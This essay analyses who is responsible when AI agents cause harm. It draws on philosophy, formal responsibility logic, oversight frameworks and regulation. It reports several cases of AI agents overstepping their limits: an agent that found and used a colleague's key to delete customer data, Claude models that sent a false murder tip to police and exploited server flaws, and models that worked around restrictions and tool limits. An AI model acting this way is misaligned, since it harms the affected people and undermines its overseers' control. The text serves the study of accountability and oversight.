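In *Actual or counterfactual?*, Xiang and colleagues extended the comparison to ten language models and found that force best explained most models' answers. The models differed from people mainly in how they judged failed lifts, though larger models came closer to human judgements. These models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, were old by the end of 2026, and lifting a box is very different from losing a database. But an interaction log mostly records what each party did, which could encourage the same error. A reviewer who counted only contributions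 would see that the agent had issued every command that night, and might overlook how easily the engineer could have narrowed its permissions before she went home.

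## Can a harm occur for which nobody is responsible?

People who divide the blame between an engineer and her agent take it for granted that somebody deserves it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that this may be false when machines learn. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and foresee how it will behave.
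2. A learning machine changes its own rules while it operates, so neither its maker nor its operator can foresee how it will behave.
3. For the same reason, neither of them really controls it.
4. The machine cannot be responsible either.
5. So when such a machine does harm, there may be nobody who is responsible.

De Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, explains why Matthias would not have been satisfied with the answer that the operator can always switch the machine off. The machine may have too much information, work too fast or handle too many variables for anyone to supervise it, and doing without it is not always realistic.

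Most coding agents fit the second premise only in part. The developer finishes training the language model before release, and the model does not normally change while it works for the engineer. Its behavior is hard to predict mainly because nobody wrote its rules and nobody can test it in every situation. An agent like MJ Rathbun, which could edit its own personality file, is closer to what Matthias had in mind.

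The fourth premise is the least disputed. A commenter on the forum post *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?* points out that a language model cannot make amends or suffer a penalty, and does not last as one coherent thing. A company could set aside money for its agent to pay victims, but the company, not the agent, would lose that money.

### Replies to Matthias

The first premise requires too much foresight. A drunk driver can be to blame for an injury that he neither intended nor foresaw. Negligence requires only that a sensible person would have taken more care to avoid harm of that kind. So the engineer could be negligent even if she didn't foresee that her agent would use a colleague's key.

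John Danaher, whose 2016 article on robots and punishment de Jong discusses, accepts that manufacturers have a duty of care but thinks machine learning makes it hard to say what the duty requires. That difficulty is a good excuse the first time a particular kind of harm occurs, but after the PocketOS deletion it is a much weaker excuse for a company that leaves powerful keys where its agents can find them.

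Unpredictability can also count against whoever deploys the machine. If a company knows it cannot predict what its agents will do, it knows something important about them, much as Köhler's dog handler does. It has accepted a risk, usually for its own benefit. The engineer, however, may not have accepted any risk if her employer told her to use the agent. Accepting a risk can also be right. Suppose a hospital tests a diagnostic system thoroughly, and the system saves fifty patients but kills one through a fault that no reasonable test would have found. The hospital knew something like this might happen, yet it is hard to see what it did wrong.

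Perhaps there is no gap in that case, because a responsibility gap requires that someone *ought* to be responsible. When patients die from rare side effects of well-tested drugs, people don't usually conclude that someone should be held responsible. Matthias needs cases in which nobody is to blame but it seems that somebody should be. Many harms that seem to warrant blame result from negligence, so somebody is to blame for them.

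In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates such gaps. He argues that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can include new kinds of technology. Besides blaming each other, people already demand explanations, object and expect better next time, and they can do some of this with an AI assistant. But the PocketOS confession shows how little an assistant's explanation may be worth. Tigard is probably right that people will adapt their practices, but it doesn't follow that anyone will deserve the blame when an agent does harm.

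People can also owe amends without deserving blame. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Others will tell him that he was not to blame, but they would think less of him if he agreed at once and felt no different from a bystander. He may owe the family an explanation, an apology and whatever help he can give. De Jong notes that Volvo, Google and Mercedes promised to accept full responsibility for collisions caused by their autonomous cars, whoever was at fault within the company. These promises give victims much of what they need, but they do not refute Matthias, because a company can promise to pay without being blameworthy.

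### Wanting somebody to blame

Danaher thinks compensation is not enough after a serious harm, because many people also want to see a wrongdoer punished. A robot is not a fit target for punishment because it lacks the necessary mental capacities, and neither is a programmer who could not have foreseen the harm. Danaher calls the result a retribution gap. Making companies strictly liable does not close this gap, because it settles who pays without making a blameless programmer deserve punishment.

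Danaher also expects people to be dissatisfied with blaming something unlike a human. Carro and Lagnado's participants had no obvious difficulty blaming an AI system that chose to hack bank accounts, but they were rating blame on a scale, which is not the same as seeing someone punished. Whether a retribution gap is itself bad depends on whether the desire for retribution is justified, and de Jong takes no position on that. Even an unjustified desire for retribution can lead people to punish somebody who doesn't deserve it.

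The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish has described how blame for a failure tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even when that person had little control over it. She calls the operator a "moral crumple zone" because, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447, where much of the attention fell on the operators and pilots.

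A moral crumple zone is in one way the opposite of a responsibility gap, since somebody gets the blame. But a gap can lead to a crumple zone, because people who find no suitable culprit may blame whoever was operating the system. If the engineer's company makes her approve each of her agent's commands, and 200 requests arrive in an hour, she cannot examine them all properly. Her approval then adds very little safety, but it lets the company blame her if a command causes harm.

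De Jong worries about cases where one party sets the goal and another chooses the means. Nyholm had suggested finding the responsible humans by asking who supervises a self-driving car, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who can best monitor it and who understands how it works. De Jong replies that the answers can be different people, for example if one person can stop the car, another can update its software and a third is best placed to monitor it. If a passenger chooses a grocery store and the car's maker chooses the route, the two have never worked together, and neither is obviously to blame when the car crashes on the way. This makes it hard to divide responsibility between people, but it does not show that none of them is responsible.

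### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a tip about an unsolved murder to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a website run by the Philadelphia police. "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", it wrote. It had seen nobody, and the page contained no description. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators.

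No user had asked Claude for the false homicide tip it sent to Philadelphia police. Anthropic was testing its own model, so it was both the developer and the nearest thing to a user, and the model chose both the example task and the steps. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's view that Claude seems only to have been producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. If so, the tip misled without anyone, including the model, intending it to.

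Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed the fake murder tip on 9 October. It also reported that models had exploited software flaws to run commands on servers, worked around restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to get past a tool's limits. According to Stan's *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026), the models had also filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department, which processed none of them.

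At least three groups of people could have prevented the tip, though nothing public identifies them by name:

| Who | What they could have done | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever wrote the model's instructions | Forbid it to submit forms | They forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms |
| Whoever set up the test | Use saved copies of webpages | The model worked on live websites |
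| Whoever monitored the tests | Notice earlier submissions | A model filed the first visa application in May, two months before the tip |

The May date comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026), which puts the other 19 applications in August, after the tip, so noticing the tip promptly might have prevented those too.

Detection was possible, but it took Anthropic 72 days. Bot Mutiny dates the discovery to 28 September. It gives 7 October as the date the police learned of the tip, although Anthropic's report gives 8 October. The police called the delay unacceptable.

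Earlier in September, the company had searched its records for a different purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, after which Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan had flagged. Somebody had to decide what to look for, and the target was break-ins like four that Anthropic already knew about. The search found no others as serious. Either the tip was not among those transcripts, or the search missed it, or it did not count as serious enough.

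None of this supports Matthias. Anyone who sends a model to perform made-up tasks on random live webpages should expect it to fill in a form with something false, even if nobody could have foreseen those exact words on that page. The list of forbidden actions suggests that its writers had thought about harmful submissions but missed some, which looks like ordinary carelessness with small consequences.

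A better candidate for a responsibility gap is a case in which Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university-hosted tool that it needed for a scientific analysis. Bot Mutiny describes how the model found a script on the university's server that returned any file it requested, used it to copy the script's own code, found a flaw in that code and ran commands on the server. A scientist who asked for an analysis would hardly think to forbid this, and so could plausibly be blameless. But Anthropic knew far more than such a scientist about what its models could do. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has since built tools that blocked all the disclosed actions in tests, and has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations. It is therefore harder to call the company blameless.

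Suppose, though, that the tip had reached a detective, who spent a week questioning an innocent neighbour. The neighbour would be owed an apology even if Anthropic had taken every sensible precaution. Anthropic could apologise, but the model could not do so in any way that should matter to him.

### Responsibility as the power to prevent

Logicians have tried to define the question precisely enough to prove results about it. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) call a party responsible for a bad outcome if the outcome occurred and the party had an action that would have prevented it whatever the others did. There is a responsibility gap if the outcome occurs and no party is responsible, and diffusion if more than one is.

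A person can be responsible under this definition without being to blame. Naumov's uncle once braked at a yellow light, and a lorry drove into the back of his car. The lorry driver could not have prevented the collision, because the lorry was too heavy to stop in time, but the uncle could have avoided it by driving on. By the definition, he alone was responsible, although he had only tried to obey the law.

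Suppose the engineer's agent had asked before deleting the volume. The customers would then have lost their data only if the agent proposed the deletion and she approved it. Jiang and Naumov give a similar example, in which two factories kill the fish in a river only if both pollute it. Either factory could have saved the fish, so both are responsible. Likewise, the agent could have prevented the loss by not proposing the deletion, and the engineer could have prevented it by vetoing the proposal, so there is diffusion of responsibility but no gap. If machines cannot be responsible, she alone is, and there is no diffusion either.

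Suppose that she sees only the volume's name and cannot tell what it holds. Under the definition, this does not excuse her, because a veto would have kept the data safe whatever was on the volume. Her ignorance would matter only if refusing could also do harm.

For example, an agent might ask the engineer at night to approve urgent updates to a live database. Some are needed to keep out an intruder, while others are faulty and erase records.

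| | She approves | She vetoes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent proposes a needed update | No harm | The intruder gets in |
| The agent proposes a faulty update | Records lost | No harm |

With full information, she knows which kind of update it is and can always prevent the harm, so she is responsible if it happens. With partial information, she sees only a request to install an update, and neither answer is sure to be safe. If responsibility requires an action that she *knew* would prevent the harm, she is not responsible for either disaster. The agent could have prevented the loss of the records by not proposing the faulty update, at least if it could tell the update was faulty. If machines cannot be responsible, nobody is, which is the gap Matthias described.

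The company could close this gap by explaining the updates better. It could also give her a third option, such as taking the database offline until morning, if the company would accept an outage. She would then have one answer certain to prevent both disasters, even if she knew no more than before.

### Gaps, fragments and dictators

Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees studied group procedures in which members judge several criteria at once, as in the discursive dilemma, and asked which of them have no responsibility gaps. A single voter can hardly ever guarantee an outcome in such a procedure. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) explains that Braham and van Hees therefore counted a member as responsible for not taking the action that would have been *most effective* in preventing the outcome.

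In 2018 they proved that a procedure of this kind without gaps or fragmentation must be a dictatorship, in which one member determines the decision. Fragmentation means that different members are responsible for different aspects of the outcome. For example, the engineer might be responsible for whether a migration had been tested and a colleague for whether the backup was valid.

The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because most professional work is fragmented, with each party responsible for a different part. A surgeon, for example, answers for the incision and an anaesthetist for the dose. This differs from diffusion, in which several parties are responsible for the same thing. Fragmentation becomes a problem when the harm comes from how the parts fit together, as when an engineer and an agent each do an acceptable job but their combined work causes data loss.

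Pavel Naumov and Jia Tao studied procedures with several steps and described an "elected dictatorship", which is less strict than a dictatorship. Every possible course of events contains a step at which some party can guarantee either outcome, but it need not always be the same party. They proved that with full information, the procedures without gaps are exactly the elected dictatorships. The engineer has this power once her agent has proposed an update, provided that she knows what kind of update it is. With partial information, the procedures without gaps fall strictly between two versions of elected dictatorship that differ in what the parties know.

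Jiang and Naumov's 2025 results concern parties who each act once, in a fixed order, knowing what the earlier ones did. The order can change who is responsible. In one of their examples, Ann, Bob and Charles will be disqualified from a salsa competition unless Ann's costume matches the colour of at least one man's. If all three choose at the same time and nobody matches, nobody is responsible, because nobody could have guaranteed a match. This is a responsibility gap. If Ann chooses first, Bob and Charles are both responsible, because each could have matched her. This is diffusion of responsibility. If Ann chooses last, only she is responsible, which avoids both the gap and the diffusion without giving her control over the men's costumes.

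It is hard to check a large procedure for these properties. Suppose three parties act in turn, and write a, b and c for what they actually do. Let γ(a, b, c) be true when the result is acceptable. The second party is responsible when

$$\neg\gamma(a,b,c)\;\wedge\;\exists b'\,\forall c'\;\gamma(a,b',c')$$

In words, the result was bad, and given what the first party had done, the second had some alternative b′ that would have made the result acceptable whatever the third did. To prove that there is never a gap, one must show that for *every* bad combination *there is* a party with an alternative that works for *every* later choice. Computer scientists classify problems by how often "every" and "there is" alternate in this way. Jiang and Naumov prove that checking for gaps is Π₃-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems with three such layers. Checking for diffusion is Π₂-complete,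 with two layers. Surprisingly, checking for the absence of both is also only Π₂-complete, which makes it easier in this sense than checking for gaps alone.

No fast general method exists for any of these checks unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. This doesn't matter for one engineer and one agent, because anyone can inspect a table with four cells. But the table for thirty agents with two options each would have more than a billion cells.

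### Responsible for the fact that nobody is

*Higher-Order Responsibility* addresses the gaps that remain. Suppose an update is needed, but the engineer's agent proposes nothing and the intruder gets in. The engineer had nothing to approve, so she could not have prevented it. The agent could not have guaranteed safety either, since she might have vetoed the update. Nobody is therefore responsible for the break-in. But if the agent had proposed the update, the intruder could have got in only if she vetoed it, and then she would have been responsible. This makes the agent responsible for the gap, which is what Jiang and Naumov call second-order responsibility.

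They give an everyday example from academic conferences. A reviewer who fails to review a paper is responsible for the missing review. If nobody assigned a reviewer, nobody is responsible for the missing review, but the committee's chair is responsible for that gap. If the chair fell ill and nobody appointed a replacement, there is also a second-order gap, because nobody is responsible for the first one. One can then look for whoever should have appointed the replacement.

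In Jiang and Naumov's model, if *n* parties act in turn, once each, somebody is responsible for any bad outcome at some order no higher than *n*. Two orders are therefore enough for an engineer and an agent. Jiang and Naumov show that checking whether responsibility up to order *d* closes every gap is Π<sub>2*d*+1</sub>-complete, so each extra order adds two levels to the problem's complexity.

The theorem guarantees a responsible party, but that party may be a machine. When the silent agent is responsible, anyone who thinks machines cannot be responsible will still see a responsibility gap. Jiang and Naumov suggest in a footnote that the responsibility of artificial agents should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers for now. That is sensible, but it is a moral decision that does not follow from the theorem.

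The models also have a problem because they start from the principle that people are responsible only if they could have done otherwise. Jiang and Naumov quote this principle from Harry Frankfurt, who stated it in 1969 to reject it. Suppose that a bug makes the approval screen run every command after a minute, whatever the engineer clicks. Unaware of the bug, she reads that a volume holds a customer's data and approves its deletion because she dislikes the customer. She is not responsible by the formal definition, because she could not have saved the data, but almost everyone would hold her responsible.

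Requiring a guarantee can also excuse too many people. The people who wrote Claude's instructions could have forbidden it to submit forms, but Anthropic reports that its models sometimes work around restrictions, so the rule would not have guaranteed that Claude didn't submit one. They are therefore not responsible for the false tip under the strict definition, but they might be under Braham and van Hees's version if adding the rule was the most effective thing they could have done.

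Who counts as responsible also depends on where the analyst starts the table. The lorry driver's table lists only braking and continuing, not keeping a safer distance. Likewise, a table for the engineer with 200 requests an hour lists only "approve" and "veto". She could have vetoed any request, so the definition makes her responsible for every bad one she approved. If the table began with her manager's decision to send her 200 requests an hour, it would have another row, and the manager might be responsible too.

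## How should oversight assign accountability when goals and means come from different parties?

Accountability is a duty that organisations assign, so they can decide in advance who must explain a harm, put it right and pay for it, even when one party chose the goal and another chose the means. A manager who sends an engineer 200 approval requests an hour has more or less decided who will be blamed if something goes wrong, but a company can make that decision more carefully.

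### Meaningful human control

One of the most widely discussed standards for such arrangements is "meaningful human control", a phrase from the political debate about autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for it. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The second, tracing, requires that it always be possible to trace what the system did back to at least one person who helped to design or operate it and who understands what the system can do and its likely effects.

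One of their examples of failed tracking is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. It did well until it was given a photo of a husky in the snow. An agent that assumes a volume holds test data because of its name is making the same kind of mistake. It will usually be right, but it is responding to the name, while the engineer cares about what the volume holds.

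Tracing does not require anyone to have intended the outcome, or to have been awake when it happened. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car, but his responsibility goes back to his decision to drink. The standard suits cases where goals and means come from different parties because it directs attention to earlier choices, such as leaving a cloud account open to any agent that finds a key.

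But the conditions don't settle whose reasons should take priority. A system can satisfy tracking by responding to the reasons of its designers or of lawmakers, even where its user's reasons differ. The engineer wants a lower cloud bill and the customers want their data kept, so somebody still has to decide which comes first. The requirement of "at least one person" is also weak, because a company could meet it by training only its most junior employee.

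### Setting limits before the run

*Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) lists four forms of oversight for coding agents: setting controls beforehand, planning together, watching live and reviewing afterwards. An engineer who goes home can't watch the agent live, and a review the next morning comes too late to protect the customers' data. Oversight of unattended work therefore depends almost entirely on setting controls beforehand and planning together.

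A written scope of authority defines what the agent may touch, spend and decide. In the office chats that Wei and colleagues staged, a written policy on cancellations helped GPT-6.1 Sol much more than it helped Llama. Crane's project rules did not prevent the loss of the PocketOS database. The company should therefore also build the scope into the agent's permissions. If the only key the agent can reach works only on test volumes, how the agent interprets its instructions matters much less.

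Written scopes also go out of date. Lindley and colleagues observe that goals, plans and roles can stay on file after their meaning for the work has changed. A rule that agents may delete anything in the test environment could be safe when written but become dangerous once someone stores customer data there. Their evidence is two studies of teams and their own experience with agents, and they have not yet tested the framework they draw from it. They also cite research which found that giving agents files of background context raised costs without generally improving results, so writing longer instructions is not an obvious remedy.

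Showing the engineer the plan before execution would let her strike out steps she doesn't want. She would surely have struck out the key, but it would not have been on the list, because the agent started looking for one only after it met the permission error. Approving a plan in advance doesn't let her reject steps the agent thinks of later, unless the agent has to come back to her whenever it leaves the plan.

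### The Reasonable Agent standard

Yao, who would have courts sort harmful steps by who planned them, also proposes what developers should build in beforehand. Under the "Reasonable Agent" standard, a developer has taken reasonable care if the product's design enforces the norms that people follow when they plan something together. It has four requirements:

| Requirement | What the product must do | In the test environment |
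|---|---|---|
| Constraint verification gates | Describe any high-risk action and get a clear yes before taking it | Ask before deleting a storage volume |
| Epistemic transparency | Show sources and uncertainty when someone may rely on a recommendation | State that only the name suggests test data |
| Runtime grounding | Check from time to time that the run still serves the user's goal | Stop at the permission error and report it |
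| Forensic logging | Keep records of instructions, tool calls, permissions and approvals that reveal any tampering | Record where the key came from |

High-risk actions include significant payments and irreversible steps. Yao derives the first three requirements from Bratman's conditions for acting together. Gates stand in for subplans that mesh, transparency for common knowledge, and grounding for responsiveness. On Yao's view, agents don't meet those conditions, so the design is supposed to supply what a human partner's intentions otherwise would. That seems a sensible use of Bratman, since the engineer needs the agent to stop at a gate whether or not it intends anything.

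Yao notes that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can already require approval before they run commands or use the network. But these approval requirements guard against technical risks, and they might not have stopped the agent that promised $31,000 for a sponsorship at Davos, because it only sent messages.

A court could check whether a product has gates and logs without understanding neural networks, which is the standard's main attraction. This is also a weakness, because a product that asks for confirmation 200 times an hour would still count as having gates. Yao admits that nobody has tested whether users would get used to the confirmations and stop reading them. A delay is sometimes better than a confirmation, as with Railway's 48-hour period for undoing deletions, which protects customers who weren't paying attention when the deletion happened.

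### What does a signature prove?

Payment systems can record a user's consent more formally than with a click. In September 2025 Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol for purchases by AI agents, in which users consent through digitally signed "mandates". A shopper who is present signs the final basket with its price, while one who will be away signs an intent mandate in advance, setting conditions such as what to buy and how much it may cost.

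A signed intent mandate is much better evidence of who must pay than of what the shopper meant to buy. A valid signature proves that someone with access to her signing key approved this exact text and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't prove that she read it. Even if she did, the mandate is a partial plan, and her intention goes no further than its terms. If she signs for running shoes at up to €120 and the agent buys an orange pair for €119, she intended to buy running shoes but had no intention about their color. She should still pay, because the shop had good reason to rely on what she signed.

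A mandate limited to 500 francs would have shown the Swiss businessman that Heyneman's agent could not pay for a sponsorship, if he had asked to see it. It would not have stopped the agent from making the promise, because the protocol governs payments and the promise was only a text message.

### How often people say yes

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code approved 93% of its permission requests. This doesn't prove that users were careless, because most of the requests may have been for harmless things like running a test. To judge that, we would need to know how often users approved something they should have refused, which the 93% figure doesn't measure.

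Figures the company had published a month earlier show how habits change with experience. New users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to have switched from checking each step to watching for trouble, though people who last for 750 sessions may have been more trusting to begin with. This is a reasonable way to work at a desk, but an engineer who leaves automatic approval on when she goes home can no longer interrupt the agent if something goes wrong.

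In a separate sample of agents' actions, Anthropic's model classified only 0.8% as irreversible. If that rate held for the engineer's 200 requests an hour, fewer than two would involve something she could not undo. Reviewing all 200 leaves her 18 seconds for each, but she would have time to examine two properly. This is a strong argument for requiring confirmation only for irreversible steps, as long as the software can identify them. It would have to detect that the volume held live data, or else treat every volume as if it might.

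### Putting one party in charge

Somebody also needs the power to stop a run and the time to review it. The most relevant experiment tested AI agents, not people. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams in which a project manager, also an AI agent, divided the work among eight coding agents. In one task, they wrote a program to decide which of 100 intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of the cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could do both, because 28 patients had sepsis and at least 27 of them had to be treated. At $4,000 per treatment and $500 per discharge, the average cost was at least $1,445.

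Teams of agents let more patients go untreated to save money than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the sepsis detection rate of the teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower than that of a single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about one point with Sonnet 4.6. On the task of recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap for Mythos Preview was only 3 points, so a company could not have predicted one result from the other.

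Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to bring the teams back to the single agent's standard. The table gives estimates across all five models.

| Change to the team | Rise in the share of sepsis cases caught (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Replacing it with a single agent | 24.1 |
| Adding a group chat | 12.5 (could be chance) |
| Having the manager write a safety document first | 15.2 |
| Naming one coder as safety lead | 26.4 |
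| Safety document and safety lead together | 31.8 |

The safety lead was responsible for the whole program's safety and could change any file. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole program's safety did not reliably help either, which casts doubt on the approach of companies that say safety is everyone's job.

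They propose diffusion of responsibility as the explanation, meaning that an agent that would deal with a danger when working alone leaves it to others when it is in a team. This differs from the formal notion that Naumov and Tao have analysed. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, and those that found it was missing patients were less likely to fix it. These differences statistically account for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but much less on the news task.

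All the models were Claude models, and the lead alone worked unevenly, with the weakest results on Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1. A human lead also has concerns that an agent doesn't, such as a promotion or a family. Still, people probably need authority at least as much as agents do. If a company names the head of infrastructure as the person who can stop an agent, but lets the agents run while he is on holiday, nobody has the authority to stop them while he is away.

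For the same reason, a specific person should be responsible for reading the logs. Anthropic had records of its tests but still took 72 days to notice Claude's false tip about a murder.

### Rules for the assistant

AI companies also publish rules for what their models should do when instructions don't cover a situation. The latest version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

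*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage most relevant to unrequested means, which says that a model can help users think about what they would want on reflection but must not treat its prediction "as a decision the user has already made". So an agent that expects the engineer to be happy about the key should still ask her. The Spec also forbids models from getting around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly. It requires them to treat side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if someone has described the task as a simulation. That would apply to the agent that breaks into a real company's system while believing it is in an exercise.

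Mowshowitz regrets that users can now override the Spec's general rule about controlling side effects. But the change has one advantage for accountability, because overriding the rule is a choice by the user that the log can record.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, distinguishes instructed from uninstructed acts and holds Claude to a higher standard for uninstructed ones. It makes a comparison with a financial adviser, who is more to blame for moving a client's money into bad investments unprompted than for doing so because the client asked. "Clear up the test environment" is an instruction to delete some things, so the agent's ordinary deletions were instructed, but its search for a key was not. Deleting the volume is harder to classify. The agent was told to delete leftovers, so the answer depends on whether the volume is described as a leftover or as customer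 data.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, has the bluntest rule of the three, that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. An agent that followed it would have stopped at the permission error. It would also give up on some jobs that a more resourceful agent could finish harmlessly, and users would notice. When Microsoft published the draft, it had not yet used it in training.

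All three documents imply that the agent should have stopped or asked before using the key, so a developer with such a document would find it hard to defend the search for a key as acceptable behaviour. But the document doesn't ensure that the agent will comply. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. When it tested earlier models against an earlier version, the later GPT-5 models had compliance rates in the mid-to-high 80s per cent. An employer should plan for the cases where an agent doesn't comply.

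### Article 14

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

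These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys.

A coding agent that clears up test environments would probably not be high-risk, so the engineer's company would not have to follow Article 14. It would still do better to adopt the article's division of labour, in which the maker makes control possible and the organisation using the system gives somebody the means to exercise it. Naming an overseer is not enough for either of them. Yao also mentions Article 86, which gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role. The customers who lost their data have no such right under the Act, but an explanation is among the first things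 they will want.

### Who answers for the deleted volume?

Accountability in the engineer's case depends on a few more facts. A supplier built the coding agent on a developer's model and set it up for her employer. (The supplier is the deployer here, although the EU would use that term for the employer.) The employer told staff to use the agent for routine jobs and did not mention keys. The supplier's product did not require confirmation before deleting storage. The developer knew from its own tests that the model sometimes searched for credentials, and had warned the supplier.

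| Party | What it settled | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer (user) | The goal, and when the run started | Explaining her instruction and what she knew |
| Employer | What the agent could reach, and how staff stored keys | Restoring the data, informing and compensating the customers, and securing the keys |
| Supplier (deployer) | Which actions needed confirmation | Explaining why this one needed none, adding the check, and repaying part of the employer's costs |
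| Developer | How the model tends to behave when something blocks it | Explaining the search for keys and working to correct it |

Each party answers for what it could have changed. The customers deal only with the employer, because they should not have to work out who configured what before anyone helps them. The engineer pays nothing, since she had no say over the keys or the missing confirmation and nobody had told her of the danger. The developer would owe part of the cost if it had withheld its test results. The colleague who left the key in a script also owes an explanation, but to the employer rather than the customers. A court might divide legal liability differently.

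Accountability would shift if the product did ask for confirmation before deleting storage but somebody had switched that off, even though the agent ran the same commands and the engineer wanted the same thing. If the employer switched it off for all staff because the requests slowed them down, the supplier no longer has to explain a missing check, and its share of the cost passes to the employer. If the engineer switched it off herself, knowing it broke a company rule, she has to answer for that, perhaps by losing permission to run agents unattended. If she did it because her manager had left her with 200 requests an hour, most of that responsibility passes to the manager.

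### What oversight costs

Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, warn that repeated requests for approval burden users, and that passing a decision to a person achieves little if they lack the context, time or expertise to make it. They recommend older research on when a machine should hand over control, which weighs the quality of a decision against the harm from delay. By that reasoning, an agent that meets a permission error while cleaning up a test environment at midnight should usually wait, because the work isn't urgent. An agent that is trying to keep out an intruder may not be able to wait, so somebody has to decide beforehand what it may do without approval.

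Detailed logs can also be used to monitor workers. A log of how long the engineer spent on each request could show whether she read it, which is often the best evidence of what she intended in approving it. Her employer could use the same log to rank staff by speed, or to discipline her for a four-second approval on a day when she had no time for a longer one. If she expects that, she may leave each request on the screen for a minute without reading it, and the timings will no longer be useful even as evidence. A company could keep a full record of the agent's actions but seal people's response times and open them only after a serious incident. However, it could not then use those times to notice early that people had stopped reading.

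The overseer may also take the blame for a system she could not control, a problem Elish calls the "moral crumple zone". Two experiments in *In the loop, out of sync* suggest that better design alone will not prevent this. The 780 participants read about Astra, an AI system that sorts hospital patients by urgency. It misjudges a patient, who dies. Participants rated the responsibility of the system, the nurse operating it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital's board. They held the nurse about equally responsible whether she had to authorise each decision or only step in when necessary, a distinction that matters a great deal to regulators.

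In the second experiment, some participants read about a system that was not under meaningful human control because it failed Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven's two conditions. They blamed the IT staff and the board more than participants who read about a system that met the conditions, though this difference between the systems explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings for the IT staff and 3% for the board. It had no detectable effect on how much participants blamed the nurse who operated the system.

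The overseer may not feel very responsible herself. In Faas and colleagues' drone experiment, people whose screen left them only one action felt much less responsible for the crash. An employer that appoints an overseer should therefore record what she was able to do as well as what she approved. The record should include how many requests she had that hour, what she could see about each one, and whether she could have stopped the run without asking anyone.
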